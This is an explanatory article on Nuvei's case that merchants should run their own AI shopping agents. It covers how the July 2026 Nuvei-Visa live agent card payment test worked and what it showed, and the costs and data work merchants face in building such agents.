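# Nuvei's case that merchants should run their own AI shopping agents

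## What the Nuvei interview says, and which Visa test it means

Advait Sinha, global head of product at the payments company Nuvei, argues that merchants should build their own AI shopping agents. He made the case in *Nuvei Says Merchants Need Their Own AI Shopping Agents* (2026), an interview that the payments news outlet PYMNTS published on 16 November as a video and article. A shopping agent is AI software that finds, chooses or buys products for a person, with some freedom to act without step-by-step instructions. The industry calls buying through such software "agentic commerce", and Visa, Mastercard and Nuvei all sell or plan services for it.

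The claim depends on who runs the agent. A merchant runs its own agent inside its site or app. The fashion brand Kings and Priests had one in a July 2026 test, in which the agent bought and paid for a product for a shopper. An outside agent, such as ChatGPT, belongs to another company and deals with many merchants. For groceries, Nuvei's *OpenAI tried to checkout. It couldn’t* describes ChatGPT helping the shopper find products while the delivery company Instacart handles checkout and fulfilment.

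Trade writing, including Nuvei's *Agentic commerce 101*, usually calls a merchant's own agent a "first-party agent" and an outside agent a "third-party agent". The second term can confuse readers because the card industry already uses it for companies rather than AI. Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024), for instance, applies it to businesses that sign up sellers for card payments and collect the proceeds on the sellers' behalf. Mastercard's *Prepare your ecommerce platform for the AI shopping era* avoids the problem by using the terms "merchant-owned" and "external" for agent channels.

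Under Sinha's definition, a merchant can run an agent that another company wrote. Mentxu Triviño, Nuvei's vice president for payment partnerships, said in a webinar posted in August that Nuvei developed the agent for the July test (Nuvei, 2026). A merchant with its own agent can also still sell through outside ones. Nuvei's *The 4 layers of agentic commerce* describes a future in which a public agent shops across many merchants and deals with each merchant's agent, which tries to get the best sale for its own business. So merchants could in principle follow both the advice to run their own agents and the advice to serve ChatGPT's users, though a merchant with a limited budget may have to choose which to do first.

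### Nuvei's business and its interest in the question

Nuvei processes payments for merchants, sends payouts, and sells fraud and risk tools. In its announcement of the July test, Nuvei (2026) said it reaches more than 200 markets and supports 150 currencies and over 720 payment methods besides the usual cards. In 53 of those markets it does "local acquiring", meaning it handles merchants' card payments within the country. PYMNTS's *Affirm and Nuvei Seek Bigger Roles in Merchants' Payment Operations* (2026) reported that Nuvei's purchase of Payoneer, which moves business payments across borders, was still pending on 10 November. Payoneer's business-to-business volume had just risen 59% to $5 billion a quarter.

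Nuvei sells to the merchants Sinha is advising, and it planned to release a first version of its service for agent payments in the second half of 2026. That is a reason to look for evidence from other sources. However, Nuvei pitches the service as a neutral layer that any agent can use to pay, whoever runs the agent, so it could still earn money by processing payments if ChatGPT ended up doing most of the buying. It needs agents to make payments and merchants to keep choosing which company processes them.

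Nuvei attributes different forecasts of this market's size to McKinsey in two documents. In the July announcement, it gives $1 trillion in agent purchases worldwide by 2030 and $3–5 trillion by 2035. In its guide, *Agentic commerce 101*, it gives $3–5 trillion by 2030, with up to $1 trillion of that in US retail alone. Nuvei does not explain why the guide gives the larger sum for a date five years earlier.

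### What PYMNTS published openly

PYMNTS keeps most of the article behind a registration form. Without registering, readers can see the headline, a one-sentence description, three highlights and the start of the text. The visible text states that merchants preparing to sell to AI agents have "two decisions to make", but it ends before describing them. According to the description, Sinha makes the case for merchant-built agents and explains a Visa payment test. The highlights are PYMNTS's own summaries of the conversation, so they may not match Sinha's wording.

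One highlight is that merchants and consumers do not know clearly who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) similarly found that standards for liability, certification and governance were emerging but "far from consistent". The companies that process merchants' card payments, however, reported 92% confidence that they could adapt their systems, which suggests that the technology is further along than the rules. The agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence because PYMNTS's research arm also worked on the index. Unclear liability also may not support Sinha's conclusion. A merchant's own agent can order the wrong size as easily as anyone else's, and the merchant might then find it harder to blame another company.

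PYMNTS's next highlight is that retailer-owned agents give sellers more say over the shopping experience. It is the only direct argument among the highlights for merchants running agents. The claim is close to true by definition, because a shop that runs the software can decide what it shows and how it behaves, which the shop cannot do inside ChatGPT. PYMNTS gives no figure for the claim, and it would take separate evidence to show that more control leads to more sales or happier customers.

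The last highlight is that Nuvei's payment test "kept shopper approval before automated checkout". This leaves open whether the shopper approved one particular product at one particular price before software completed the purchase, or a standing rule, such as permission to spend up to a certain amount on clothes. The difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust such a system, because a shopper who has approved a rule may learn about a purchase only after it has happened.

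### Two Visa tests

Visa took part in two tests of AI shopping in 2026, and a reader of the November interview could easily think of the wrong one. On 2 July, Nuvei and Visa announced that a merchant's agent had made a live card payment. On 5 November, eleven days before the interview, Visa (2026) released the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, a set of shopping tasks for AI models. The benchmark drew attention for its finding that models failed 42.8% of their runs.

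| | The payment test | The benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Who ran it | Nuvei and Visa, with the technology provider Arvato Systems, Kings and Priests, and several banks and card companies | Visa |
| What it tested | Whether a merchant's agent could start and complete a real card payment | Whether 22 AI models could learn a shopper's needs and then rightly buy or decline to buy, in 15 shopping tasks |
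| What it did not test | How well an agent chooses products; payments by outside agents | Checkout, payment and placing the order |

The tests have almost no overlap. An agent could pass the benchmark by choosing the right television without being able to pay for it, and the July payment would have gone through even if the agent had picked a shirt the shopper disliked. Visa also treats the two separately. The July payment used Visa Intelligent Commerce, the company's collection of products and partnerships for agent purchases, while Visa describes the benchmark as complementary research that is not directly part of that collection.

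The interview appears to refer to the July payment test. This is an inference, because the open part of the article neither dates nor names the test, but the wording supports it fairly well. PYMNTS describes a payment test and calls it Nuvei's, whereas the benchmark does not yet include payment (Visa plans to add it) and Visa's announcement of the benchmark does not mention Nuvei. The July test also fits Sinha's subject, since the agent that paid was a merchant's own.

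On balance, the July test is much the most likely to be the one Sinha meant, because Nuvei has publicised it most and still presents it as the proof behind its product. But Nuvei had already joined another Visa pilot, called Agent Enabler, which Crowdfund Insider's *Nuvei to Support Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol for AI Agents* describes as preparing payment processors for purchases by agents. Nuvei also announced in July that it was working with Visa to bring the new capabilities towards production, so Sinha may have meant a later trial. Nuvei's July account also differs on approval. Nuvei wrote of spending caps and approved categories that the shopper had set, and mentioned no separate moment at which the shopper approved the purchase. That may be only a difference of wording, since a shopper who sets a cap has approved something before checkout.

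PYMNTS doesn't say in the open text that Sinha was responding to the benchmark's poor results, though the closeness of the dates might also suggest it. Nuvei was already arguing for merchants' own agents in July, four months before the benchmark came out.

### Who takes part in a card payment, and where the agent enters

The payment test and the argument about liability both depend on who does what in a card payment. Suppose a shopper buys a €60 shirt from an online clothes shop. The shop is the merchant, and the bank that gave the shopper the card is the issuer. The shop has a contract with an acquirer, the company that processes its card payments. A card network such as Visa connects the acquirer and the issuer.

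The shopper types in the card number and presses "pay". The shop passes the details to its acquirer, which sends a request through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account can cover €60 and that the purchase does not look like fraud, then approves or declines it. The answer returns by the same route, usually within seconds, and the shop confirms the order if the issuer approved it. Later, the issuer pays the acquirer through the network, the acquirer pays the shop after fees, and the €60 appears on the shopper's statement. The industry calls this the four-party model. The parties are the shopper, the merchant, the acquirer and the issuer, and the network links them.

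Most shopping agents don't make the payment. *Agentic commerce 101*, from Nuvei, describes an agent that searches, compares and recommends, then sends the shopper to the shop's website to pay as usual. The card issuer sees a normal online purchase and doesn't need to know that an AI suggested the product.

When the agent pays, the shopper first gives it a mandate, a recorded permission that states what the agent may buy and within what limits, such as a white shirt in medium for no more than €60. The agent then starts the payment itself. Albu (2026), reporting on the July test for the trade publication The Paypers, noted that the agent never holds the real card number. In that test it used a tokenized credential, a substitute for the number that works only under set conditions. The payment request then goes through the acquirer, network and issuer as usual.

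The issuer has a less familiar judgment to make, because the checks it has relied on for decades assume a human buyer. Nuvei's *Agentic commerce* lists several of these assumptions: authentication depends on a person approving at the time of purchase, fraud scoring is based on human patterns of behaviour, and dispute rules assume that the cardholder made the purchase. With an agent, the issuer also needs to know which software is making the request, whom it is acting for and whether the shirt falls within the mandate. Adrian Trache, Visa's head of product for Southern Europe, said in the August webinar that Visa was adding data fields to its payment messages to carry this information, but he declined to list them in public.

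Trache also described the problem as one of trust between three parties: the shopper has to trust the agent, the agent has to trust the shop, and the shop has to trust that the order reflects what the shopper wants. Who runs the agent affects this trust, even though the payment takes the same route either way. If the shop runs it, the agent doesn't have to check an unfamiliar seller, and the shop has the shopper's instructions on its own systems. The shopper is arguably worse off, because the seller now runs the software that makes the choices.

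In the July test, Kings and Priests was the merchant and Visa was the network. The issuers included Alpha Bank, Piraeus Bank and Bank of Cyprus. Arvato Systems handled everything before and after the payment, such as product and customer information. Nuvei processed the payment as acquirer and had also built the agent that requested it.

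## How the Nuvei and Visa payment test worked

Mentxu Triviño of Nuvei and Adrian Trache of Visa first discussed the July payment test at an industry event in Ibiza about a year earlier. Triviño said in Nuvei's August webinar that they wanted to know whether an agent's payment could work on real payment infrastructure rather than in a demonstration.

### The participants

The merchant, Kings and Priests, had its agent on Arvato Systems' commerce platform, with Nuvei as acquirer and Visa as card network.

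Nuvei named six issuers. Alpha Bank and Piraeus Bank are Greek, Bank of Cyprus is Cypriot, and Bank Leumi, CAL and MAX are Israeli. Nuvei described all six as issuing partners "across Europe", but Trache said more precisely in the webinar that the issuers came from several European countries and from outside Europe. Visa chose this mix to see how such payments work under different regulators and banking systems.

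All six had already joined Visa Agentic Ready, a programme in which issuers test payments by agents on live systems under controlled conditions. Visa launched it on 17 March with 21 named partners (Visa, 2026). On 2 July, the day of Nuvei's announcement, Visa (2026) reported that it was working with over 30 European issuers on live purchases by agents, at merchants including the travel site lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers. CaixaBank, a Spanish bank, also announced its first agent payment with Visa that day, so Nuvei's test was one of several.

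The test differed in design from the purchases Visa described. In those, agents went to independent merchants' websites, and the merchants needed a way to tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot. Visa offers its Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose, which lets an agent prove its identity to a website. Nuvei had supported the protocol's launch, according to FX News Group's *Nuvei supports Visa Trusted Agent Protocol*, but did not mention it in the July release. Kings and Priests had less need of the protocol because the agent was its own.

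Nuvei's release calls the software a merchant's AI agent, but Triviño said in the webinar that Nuvei wrote it to get the test running sooner. The test is therefore little guide to how hard it would be for other merchants to build an agent, because Kings and Priests didn't have to build one. It is also weak evidence for Nuvei's claim that any agent will be able to pay through its planned service, since the only agent known to have done so came from Nuvei.

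### One purchase, step by step

The participants have not published a full account of any purchase in the test, so parts of the sequence below come from Visa's general description of Visa Intelligent Commerce, the product the test used. Visa says on its product page that it is still deploying the product and that the final version may lack some features, so the July payments may have differed in detail. The example is again the €60 shirt.

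1. The shopper sets limits, such as €60 and clothing only. Nuvei documented this step, reporting "spend caps and approved categories" that the shopper had set. It did not publish the limits.

2. The shopper's card becomes a tokenized credential. Nuvei documented this too. The details are inferred from Visa, which describes a shopper who proves her identity to her card issuer and creates a passkey, a digital key that she unlocks on her own device, for instance with a fingerprint. Visa then ties the credential to one agent, so that no other software can use it.

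3. The agent finds the shirt. The participants documented that the agent ran on Arvato's platform and started the purchase. They did not say what the shopper asked for, what the agent offered or what it bought. Visa Intelligent Commerce can also send an agent signals about a shopper's past spending, and it is unknown whether this agent received any.

4. The shopper approves the purchase. The evidence for this is PYMNTS's summary of the November interview. The form of the approval is an inference: in Visa's description, the shopper picks a product and confirms with her passkey.

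5. The agent collects payment credentials from Visa that work for a specific amount and merchant, here €60 at Kings and Priests. This step is inferred entirely from Visa's description.

6. The payment request travels through Nuvei and Visa to the issuer. Trache documented the route in the webinar, and Nuvei reported that the issuers authorized payments.

7. The money settles. Nuvei documented settlement on Visa's live network. The participants reported nothing on delivery or refunds.

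### Who enforces the shopper's limits

A spending cap offers little protection if only the agent enforces it, because a faulty agent could exceed it. Visa's design adds two checks outside the agent. Visa compares the agent's request for credentials with the instruction the shopper authenticated, and later compares the merchant's payment request with the credentials it issued. If the agent tries to buy a €90 jacket on a €60 instruction, the first check should stop it. If the agent requests €60 but the shop then tries to charge €90, the second check should stop the payment.

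For the second check, Visa has to match the shop the agent named to the shop in the acquirer's message, and the two may carry different identifiers. Visa says a mechanism for linking them is one of the things still needed around the product. Matching was probably easy in the July test, which involved one merchant and one acquirer, but it would be harder across millions of shops.

The approved category is less clear than the cap, because Nuvei has not said whether "clothing" in the July test meant a type of shop or a type of product. Card networks classify merchants by type of business, so a limit based on the type of shop would have allowed anything Kings and Priests sells. An ordinary payment request usually doesn't list what is in the basket, so if the limit applied to products, some software with access to the basket had to check them, possibly the agent itself.

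The issuer cannot see what the shopper told the agent. Visa's new data fields are meant to solve this problem by identifying the agent and confirming the shopper's mandate and intent. Albu reported that the fields will appear in both authorization and clearing requests. The issuer uses an authorization request to decide whether to approve a payment, and later receives the final details in a clearing request so that the money can move. With the same information in both, the issuer could match the final charge to the agent and the shopper's permission, which would also help in a dispute.

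Trache expects the fields to raise approval rates, which is sensible because an issuer that can see a valid mandate has less reason to decline a purchase. But he gave no figures and did not say whether the July payments already included the new fields.

### What "inside the agent" means

Nuvei stresses in its release that the agent paid "inside the agent, with no hand-off to a separate payment flow". The shopper did not have to go to a checkout page to type in card details. Less changed for the banks, since the request took its usual route.

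The phrase does describe something different from the more basic kind of agent payment. Visa says an agent may deliver the credentials by filling in a shop's guest checkout form, as a person would, or through a direct software connection if the merchant has one. Form-filling works at shops that have done nothing to prepare, but a redesigned page can break it. A merchant's own agent can connect directly to the merchant's systems, and the July test presumably worked that way. Carsten Bruning of Arvato Systems said in the release that the test proved payment "can complete inside the agent rather than on the merchant site".

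### How autonomous the agent was

Nuvei later cited the test in an article saying that an autonomous AI agent has completed a real payment, although its July release did not use the word "autonomous". The article also links to a piece about "Europe's first autonomous agent payment". PYMNTS described a more modest test, in which the shopper still gave approval before the automated checkout.

The two accounts conflict only if "autonomous" means that the agent decided what to buy. The interview left open whether the shopper approved one particular product or only a standing rule, but Visa's documents suggest it was a particular product. In Visa's worked example, a shopper called Julie selects a pair of shoes, the agent asks her to authenticate with her passkey, and she is then told that the purchase is complete. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025), a guide for companies connecting their agents,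 also says that the agent retrieves the payment credentials only after the customer has chosen from a list of options it shows them.

Visa also reported that passkeys secured every transaction completed in the Agentic Ready programme, and linked each to a verified user and that user's "explicit instruction". The Nuvei test appears to belong to that programme, because Visa's Mathieu Altwegg discussed the test in terms of the programme in Nuvei's release. This suggests that a person confirmed something with a passkey, but it is unclear what they confirmed, because an "explicit instruction" could also be a request such as "buy me a white shirt under €60 when one is in stock".

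Caps and category limits can be useful even when the shopper approves each item, so Nuvei's mentioning only those limits doesn't rule out such approval, though it is the best argument against it. In Nuvei's outline of a future agent payment, the shopper authorizes the purchase after the agent recommends options, and the same authorization sets a limit, such as $200. The limit protects the shopper if the agent goes wrong after the approval.

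Most likely, the agent helped find the product, the shopper approved the purchase, and the agent completed the checkout alone. That is a real step beyond an assistant that sends the shopper to a website. Visa (2025) described four stages for AI in payments (recommending, initiating, transacting and orchestrating) and placed most interactions at the time in the first. The July agent went beyond recommending, but it probably did not decide to spend the money.

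The shopper's role varied considerably in other European tests. In an earlier Agentic Ready purchase, an agent bought a book with a Santander card "without manual input from the consumer", according to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*. That sounds more autonomous than the Nuvei test, but the phrase may cover only authorization, payment and settlement, which are automated anyway. A payment announced in Amsterdam on 2 June was more like the Nuvei test. Global Retail Alliance's *Europe’s First Live Agentic Payment Moves from Theory to Production* (2026), a second-hand account, describes a merchant's agent that searched for an anniversary gift within a budget, found concert tickets and bought them only after the consumer explicitly approved.

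European law gives banks a reason to keep the shopper involved. Rules on Strong Customer Authentication generally require a person paying online to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a registered phone and a fingerprint. This is harder when the shopper isn't present, such as when an agent buys the shirt at three in the morning using permission given the week before. Altwegg said that authentication would continue "to evolve as the model scales", which suggests that Visa does not consider the matter settled.

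Andreas Moos of Arvato Systems said in the webinar that shoppers can give an agent varying degrees of autonomy. An agent might tell a shopper that a sold-out item is back and ask whether to buy it. For pet food that runs out every four weeks, the shopper might let the agent reorder under fixed rules without asking. Moos suggested that merchants could start with these uses, but he did not include them in his account of the July purchases, so the test is not evidence that shoppers can safely give agents that much autonomy.

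### What the test showed

The test showed that a merchant's agent can complete a card payment on the existing network, with real cards and a real shop, and that issuers in at least three countries will approve it. Trache said the participants had used "no mockups, no demos, no HTML simulation". The number of issuers matters because each bank runs its own fraud checks, and a payment that one bank approves may look suspicious to another.

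Nuvei's claims to have been first should be treated with caution. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Santander Complete EU’s First Agentic Payment* reported a live payment by an agent on 2 March, four months earlier. A month before Nuvei's announcement, Mastercard's van de Walle (2026) wrote in *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* that Europe had already "moved from concept to reality". On its product site, Nuvei makes the narrower claim that it completed the first agent payment authorized across multiple issuing partners in Europe. This claim is harder to dismiss, although Visa announced purchases with many more issuers on the same day.

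Nuvei and Visa do not appear to have published the number of purchases, the amounts, the share that issuers approved or any errors. None of these figures is in Nuvei's release, the webinar transcript, Albu's report on the webinar or The Paypers' news story. The agent must have made several purchases, because a card payment needs approval from only one issuer. If all six named issuers approved a payment, the agent made at least six. Nuvei's release is unclear on this point, since it refers to "the transaction" in one sentence and "agentic payments" in the next.

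Even if six payments all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming that each payment had the same independent chance of failing. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 payments without a failure. The participants may have made far more than six, as Trache spoke of a "relevant mass of cards and consumers" that could take part. But without a count, the test supports the claim that such payments can work and gives almost no evidence of how often they do.

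The speakers were also vague about problems. The moderator, Dwayne Gefferie, opened the webinar by promising to cover "what broke along the way". Trache later said real-world tests expose new friction points, but he named none. When asked why the transaction had been so hard to carry out, Triviño said the experience was less about difficulty than about learning by doing, with no earlier example to copy. Gefferie asked Moos what the shopper had seen, but Moos described possible future uses.

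The participants reported that payments stayed within the caps and categories, which shows that the system let permitted purchases through. They did not report trying a forbidden purchase, so their account doesn't show whether the controls would block one. Testing that would mean sending the agent to buy a €90 jacket with a €60 cap, or feeding it a fake product page, and seeing whether Visa or the issuer refused the payment. That result would probably be the most useful one for a shopper deciding whether to hand over a card.

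### From test to service

Nuvei does not appear to have announced the service's launch by early December, which leaves it a few weeks to meet its target of the second half of 2026. "Initial availability" could also come before shoppers can pay through agents, because the planned release includes a sandbox where developers can test without real money.

Certification may take time. Visa's current developer instructions describe three environments: a sandbox, a certification environment that also uses test data, and live production. A company needs Visa's approval to move from each to the next. It must also register its agent so that Visa can check the agent's digital signature whenever it requests payment credentials. In July, Nuvei wrote that it was "intending to certify" its service with Visa and Mastercard, and in its later article it wrote that certification was under way. The July payments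 therefore probably ran under special arrangements for the pilot, and merchants may not be able to get the same agent on ordinary terms today.

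## The case for merchants running their own shopping agents

The publicly available part of PYMNTS's interview with Sinha gives only one reason for merchants to build their own agents, which is that they get more control over the shopping experience. The rest of the argument comes from Sinha's colleagues at Nuvei: chief executive Phil Fayer, Triviño, and Asaf Ben Gal, the director of AI and analytics. Ben Gal wrote the fullest version in Nuvei's *The four layers powering agentic commerce* (2026). Sinha may agree with all of it, but there is no public record of that.

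Nuvei argues that shopping is moving to AI agents, and that whoever runs an agent decides which products the shopper sees and learns what the shopper wants. A merchant that relies on ChatGPT therefore gives up that control and information to OpenAI. A merchant with its own agent keeps both, and can make its early mistakes on its own site and under its own rules. It applies the same controls to outside agents once they start buying in volume.

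### Shopping moves into agents

Fayer, in Nuvei's July release, called buying through agents "the next evolution of digital commerce". Triviño said in the August webinar that AI first helped people find things, then helped them buy, and will next buy for them. Neither showed that shoppers are moving to agents. A month after the release, Nuvei's chief revenue officer admitted in Nuvei's (2026) account of a customer meeting that consumer demand "is not here yet". The officer pointed to Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in March after five months and almost no sales.

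The officer wants merchants to prepare anyway, partly because Juniper Research forecasts that agent purchases will grow from about $8 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2030. The market would have to almost quadruple every year for four years to reach that. If it doubled each year, it would reach $128 billion, less than a tenth of the forecast.

Even if Juniper is right, its forecast doesn't show whose agents will do the buying. If shoppers take everything to ChatGPT, a clothes shop's own agent could sit unused. Ben Gal responds that public agents will deal with merchants' agents. In his example, a public agent requests "a £120 running shoe shipping by Tuesday". The merchant's agent checks the catalogue, stock and delivery options, and puts together the best offer the shop can make. If nothing matches exactly, it can suggest an alternative or apply a promotion.

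This is the most persuasive part of Nuvei's case, because it gives a merchant a reason to have an agent even if outside agents dominate. But Ben Gal also writes that public agents compare products as rows in a table, and a shop can supply those rows without running an agent. The merchant's agent would be useful mainly when no product in the table is a good fit, for instance when one shoe costs £118 but ships on Wednesday and another ships on time but costs £125. How often that happens and whether public agents will negotiate are unknown.

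### Who decides what the shopper sees

Moos, of Arvato Systems, said in Nuvei's webinar that when a merchant sells through an agent on someone else's platform, the shopper may never see the merchant's shop, listings or advertising. If many shops sell the same item, the agent may choose on price, availability and delivery time alone, giving no weight to a reputation that a shop has spent years building. Triviño concluded that "the customer relationship needs to stay with the merchant".

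Companies other than Nuvei accept a version of this argument. *Agentic AI commerce*, by the consultancy Bain & Company, gives the example of Magic Apron, an assistant that the American hardware chain Home Depot offers only on its own website. Magic Apron can use customer and purchase records that outside agents lack. Bain adds that retailers will still need to negotiate for data on purchases that shoppers complete elsewhere, so a merchant's own agent solves only part of the problem.

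Nuvei's advice that merchants build their own agent first could be good advice for Ralph Lauren and bad advice for a shop that opened last year. According to *How to get ready for agentic commerce in an evolving landscape*, by the payments company Stripe, merchants' own agents, such as Ralph Lauren's Ask Ralph, mainly deepen relationships with known customers, while outside agents largely bring in new ones. A famous brand has millions of customer relationships to protect, but a new shop has few and needs strangers to find it. Stripe's *Agent-ready retail* presents a branded assistant as one of three routes open to retailers, alongside selling through outside platforms.

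### Learning at home and extending later

Nuvei argues on its product site that merchants who start with their own agents "learn this channel on ground they own". A shop can begin with an agent that only answers questions, then let it fill a cart, then let it pay for small orders, and it can switch the agent off if something goes wrong. Moos agreed that a merchant can set its own policies for its own agent, but warned about straying too far from what others do. If a shop's agent spends €200 without asking when most agents ask at €50, the shop could lose a customer's trust over one bad purchase.

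Nuvei promises in its release that "the same controls" will extend to outside agents as the market develops. Some of them should, because a stock check or a limit on order size works the same way whoever runs the agent. Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, written for the AI company Anthropic, likewise expect the rules that restrain a merchant's own agent to let the merchant open its systems to outside agents safely.

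Identity checks are harder to extend to outside agents. A merchant doesn't have to verify an agent it runs itself, so the July payment test gave the participants no practice at recognising outside ones. Starting with its own agent lets a merchant postpone that problem, which is reasonable if outside agents arrive slowly but less so if they arrive all at once.

### What the advisory board told Nuvei

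Nuvei cites its customers to support putting merchants' own agents first. It said in its release that merchants at its Global Customer Advisory Board that week "identified first-party agentic capabilities as the immediate priority". It repeats the claim on its product site and adds that this is "not a guess at where the market is going".

The board met for two days in late June at Beaverbrook, a country estate south of London. Nuvei does not appear to have published how many merchants attended, which ones, what it asked them or whether they voted. Its chief revenue officer described the guests as some of the industry's most advanced payments leaders. The guests therefore ran payments and already had ties to Nuvei. People who run a shop's website or marketing might have answered differently.

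The officer's account lists seven lessons from the meeting, but not the ranking. According to the officer, the guests wanted a say in how the industry defines agents' identity and liability, but they first asked for reliable processing, accurate reports and consistent settlement. The two accounts are compatible if merchants put their own agents ahead of other agent projects, but put accurate reports ahead of all agent projects. The press release included only the first of these priorities, which is the more flattering one.

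The meeting also came too late to have shaped the strategy much. Nuvei issued the release within days of it. By then, preparations for the payment test had been going on for about a year, and Ben Gal had been recommending merchant agents since February. The board may well have agreed with the plan, but agreement from invited customers is weaker evidence than an unprompted request from them.

Nuvei's case has a little outside support. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said in a statement for Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* that merchants want more control over how AI engages their customers. Visa also sells services for agent payments, so this is a second vendor's report of what customers say. A poll during Nuvei's webinar points slightly the other way. The audience's top concerns were trust and fraud, the choice of protocol, and commercial readiness,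 all almost level, and the moderator was surprised that customer relationships and data did not rank higher. Nuvei did not say how many people voted.

### Two jobs for a merchant's agent

The most concrete examples of what a merchant might gain are Moos's back-in-stock alert and pet-food refill. Suppose the €60 white shirt has sold out in medium. Many shops offer to email the shopper when it's back in stock, but she then has to come back, find the shirt and pay, and she may not bother. Moos's agent would message her, perhaps on WhatsApp, and buy the shirt if she agrees.

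The shop saves a sale it might have lost. It also gets what Moos called, in Albu's report, a "pre-qualified demand pipeline", a list of people who have already said what they want to buy. A shop could use the list to decide how many medium shirts to reorder. It would also need a rule for who gets one if forty people are waiting and twelve shirts arrive.

Nuvei's written summary of the webinar describes a version in which the agent buys the shirt as soon as it is back in stock, under rules the shopper approved earlier, so she has to think harder about those rules. Nuvei's *How well do you know your agent?* (2026) mentions four kinds of limit a mandate can contain: amounts, categories, time windows and named merchants. For the shirt, she might allow one purchase from this shop, in white and medium, for at most €65 including delivery, within the next 30 days. The time limit is easy to forget,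 but without it the agent could buy the shirt months after she has found another one.

For the four-weekly pet-food refill, the shopper sets the product, quantity and interval, and ideally a price ceiling and what to do if the usual brand is unavailable. The merchant gets 13 orders a year without winning the customer back each time. Ordinary subscriptions already do most of this. An agent would improve on them mainly by handling exceptions, such as skipping a delivery when the dog is away or asking before it sends a substitute.

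Moos also proposed an agent that watches for discounts and can buy under the shopper's rules. The merchant's gain is less clear here. The agent would bring in some sales that otherwise wouldn't happen, but a shopper prepared to pay €60 might tell it to wait for €45. The shopper also has reason to be cautious, since she is telling the seller the most she will pay.

An outside agent could do all of these jobs if it had current stock and prices. The merchant has the advantage of knowing first when the shirts arrive and already having permission to contact some of its customers. Moos gave no sales figures for any of the examples. Arvato Systems supplies the technology for such projects.

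### What "build" can mean

To build an agent, a merchant normally rents an AI model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and builds software around it. Hardly any would train their own. Shazal and Koen describe the core of the agent as a loop in which the model reads the shopper's request, calls a tool such as the catalogue search or the cart, reads the result, and continues until it has finished the task. The loop is simple, and most of the work of building an agent is in the systems it connects to.

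A merchant that writes its own agent has to make those connections, set limits, decide what the agent remembers and test all of it. Large companies do this, including the travel site Priceline and the food delivery company Zomato, which both run their own assistants. The work can be slow. Amazon says it took years to develop its shopping technology, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is now selling its AI shopping technology to other retailers*.

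Adapting a kit is quicker, and Anthropic released one for its Claude models on 2 September 2026, which it calls a blueprint. It contains working code for a shopping agent that runs in the merchant's site or app, with versions for retail, travel, telecoms and ticketing. The agent can search the catalogue, compare products, remember preferences, fill a cart and answer questions about returns. The kit also includes a "merchant agent" that helps the shop's staff with stock, prices and promotions. Ben Gal uses the same term for an agent that deals with buyers.

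The kit has no payment function. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard* reported that Anthropic left out payment protocols, product catalogues and advertising, and that Shopify's version sends the shopper to the store's usual checkout. Shazal and Koen explain this as a safety measure, since the shopper presses a button to place the order and the agent cannot charge a card. An agent made from the kit therefore cannot do everything Nuvei's agent did in July, or run Moos's automatic refills. A merchant that wants those functions has to add a payment provider, and Nuvei is offering to be that provider.

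The merchant also has to maintain the agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude for commerce*, the code is an unsupported reference implementation, and Anthropic does not maintain it or guarantee any level of service. If the agent quotes wrong prices, the merchant has to fix it. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a similar open-source kit, built with OpenAI, that can also serve outside agents.

A merchant can also buy something closer to a finished service. Amazon offers its shopping assistant to other retailers, starting with the handbag brand Kate Spade. The Next Web noted that retailers still have to connect, customise and test it, and that it runs on Amazon's cloud, so a retailer would depend on a company that may also be its biggest competitor. In October, the product search software company Constructor announced a checkout tool for agents that works with Stripe, according to PYMNTS's *Constructor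 Teams With Stripe to Debut Agentic Checkout Tool* (2026).

Published set-up times range from minutes to months because they measure different things. On Anthropic's launch page, the website builder Wix says its engineers had an agent answering prompts within fifteen minutes. According to the technology vendor Digital Applied (2026), Kate Spade tested its assistant for about two and a half months before opening it to shoppers, and Amazon aims for deployment in roughly 60 days. Two months is probably the better guide for a service that customers can use, since fifteen minutes is only enough to produce a demonstration.

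### Product, stock and price data

Whichever route a merchant takes, it has to supply correct data. Moos asked for "zero-defect data", which no large shop will ever have, but getting close is worthwhile because an agent may skip a shirt with no size listed, while a person may look at the photo or send an email. Ben Gal reports that merchants who fill in at least 95% of product attributes often see their products recommended more, though he gives no source.

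A tutorial by the commerce software company commercetools shows what the work is like. In commercetools' *Build a shopping agent with the Anthropic commerce-agents blueprint*, a merchant connects Anthropic's kit to a commercetools catalogue and has to check for a series of faults, many of which produce no error message:

- If the shop hasn't marked colour as searchable, a shopper who asks for a red shirt gets no results, even if the shop has hundreds.
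- If the currency or country setting is missing, products come back without a price.
- If the shop has a discount running and the agent reads the list price, it quotes too much.
- If a product has no stock record, the agent can mistake it for one that is sold out.

In most of these cases the agent works as programmed, and the shopper concludes that the shop is empty or expensive. Anthropic designed its kit to restrict the agent to products and prices in the catalogue. That should stop the agent from making up products or prices, but it can't correct a price that someone entered wrongly. The tutorial leaves the merchant to add a login system before real shoppers use the agent, because the generated code doesn't check users' identities.

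Only 15% of merchants have structured product data that agents can use, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Says Small Merchants Could Move Faster on AI Shopping* (2026). Cleaning up the catalogue is a fairly safe investment because outside agents need this data too. A shop that did only the data work would still be better placed to sell through ChatGPT, so the need for better data isn't an argument for merchants running their own agents.

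### Whether small merchants can afford it

The obvious objection to Sinha's advice is that it suits only companies with engineers. A small clothes shop may have one person who both runs the website and packs orders. PYMNTS reported in the same article that 11% of small and medium-sized merchants are ready for agents, compared with 19% of large ones.

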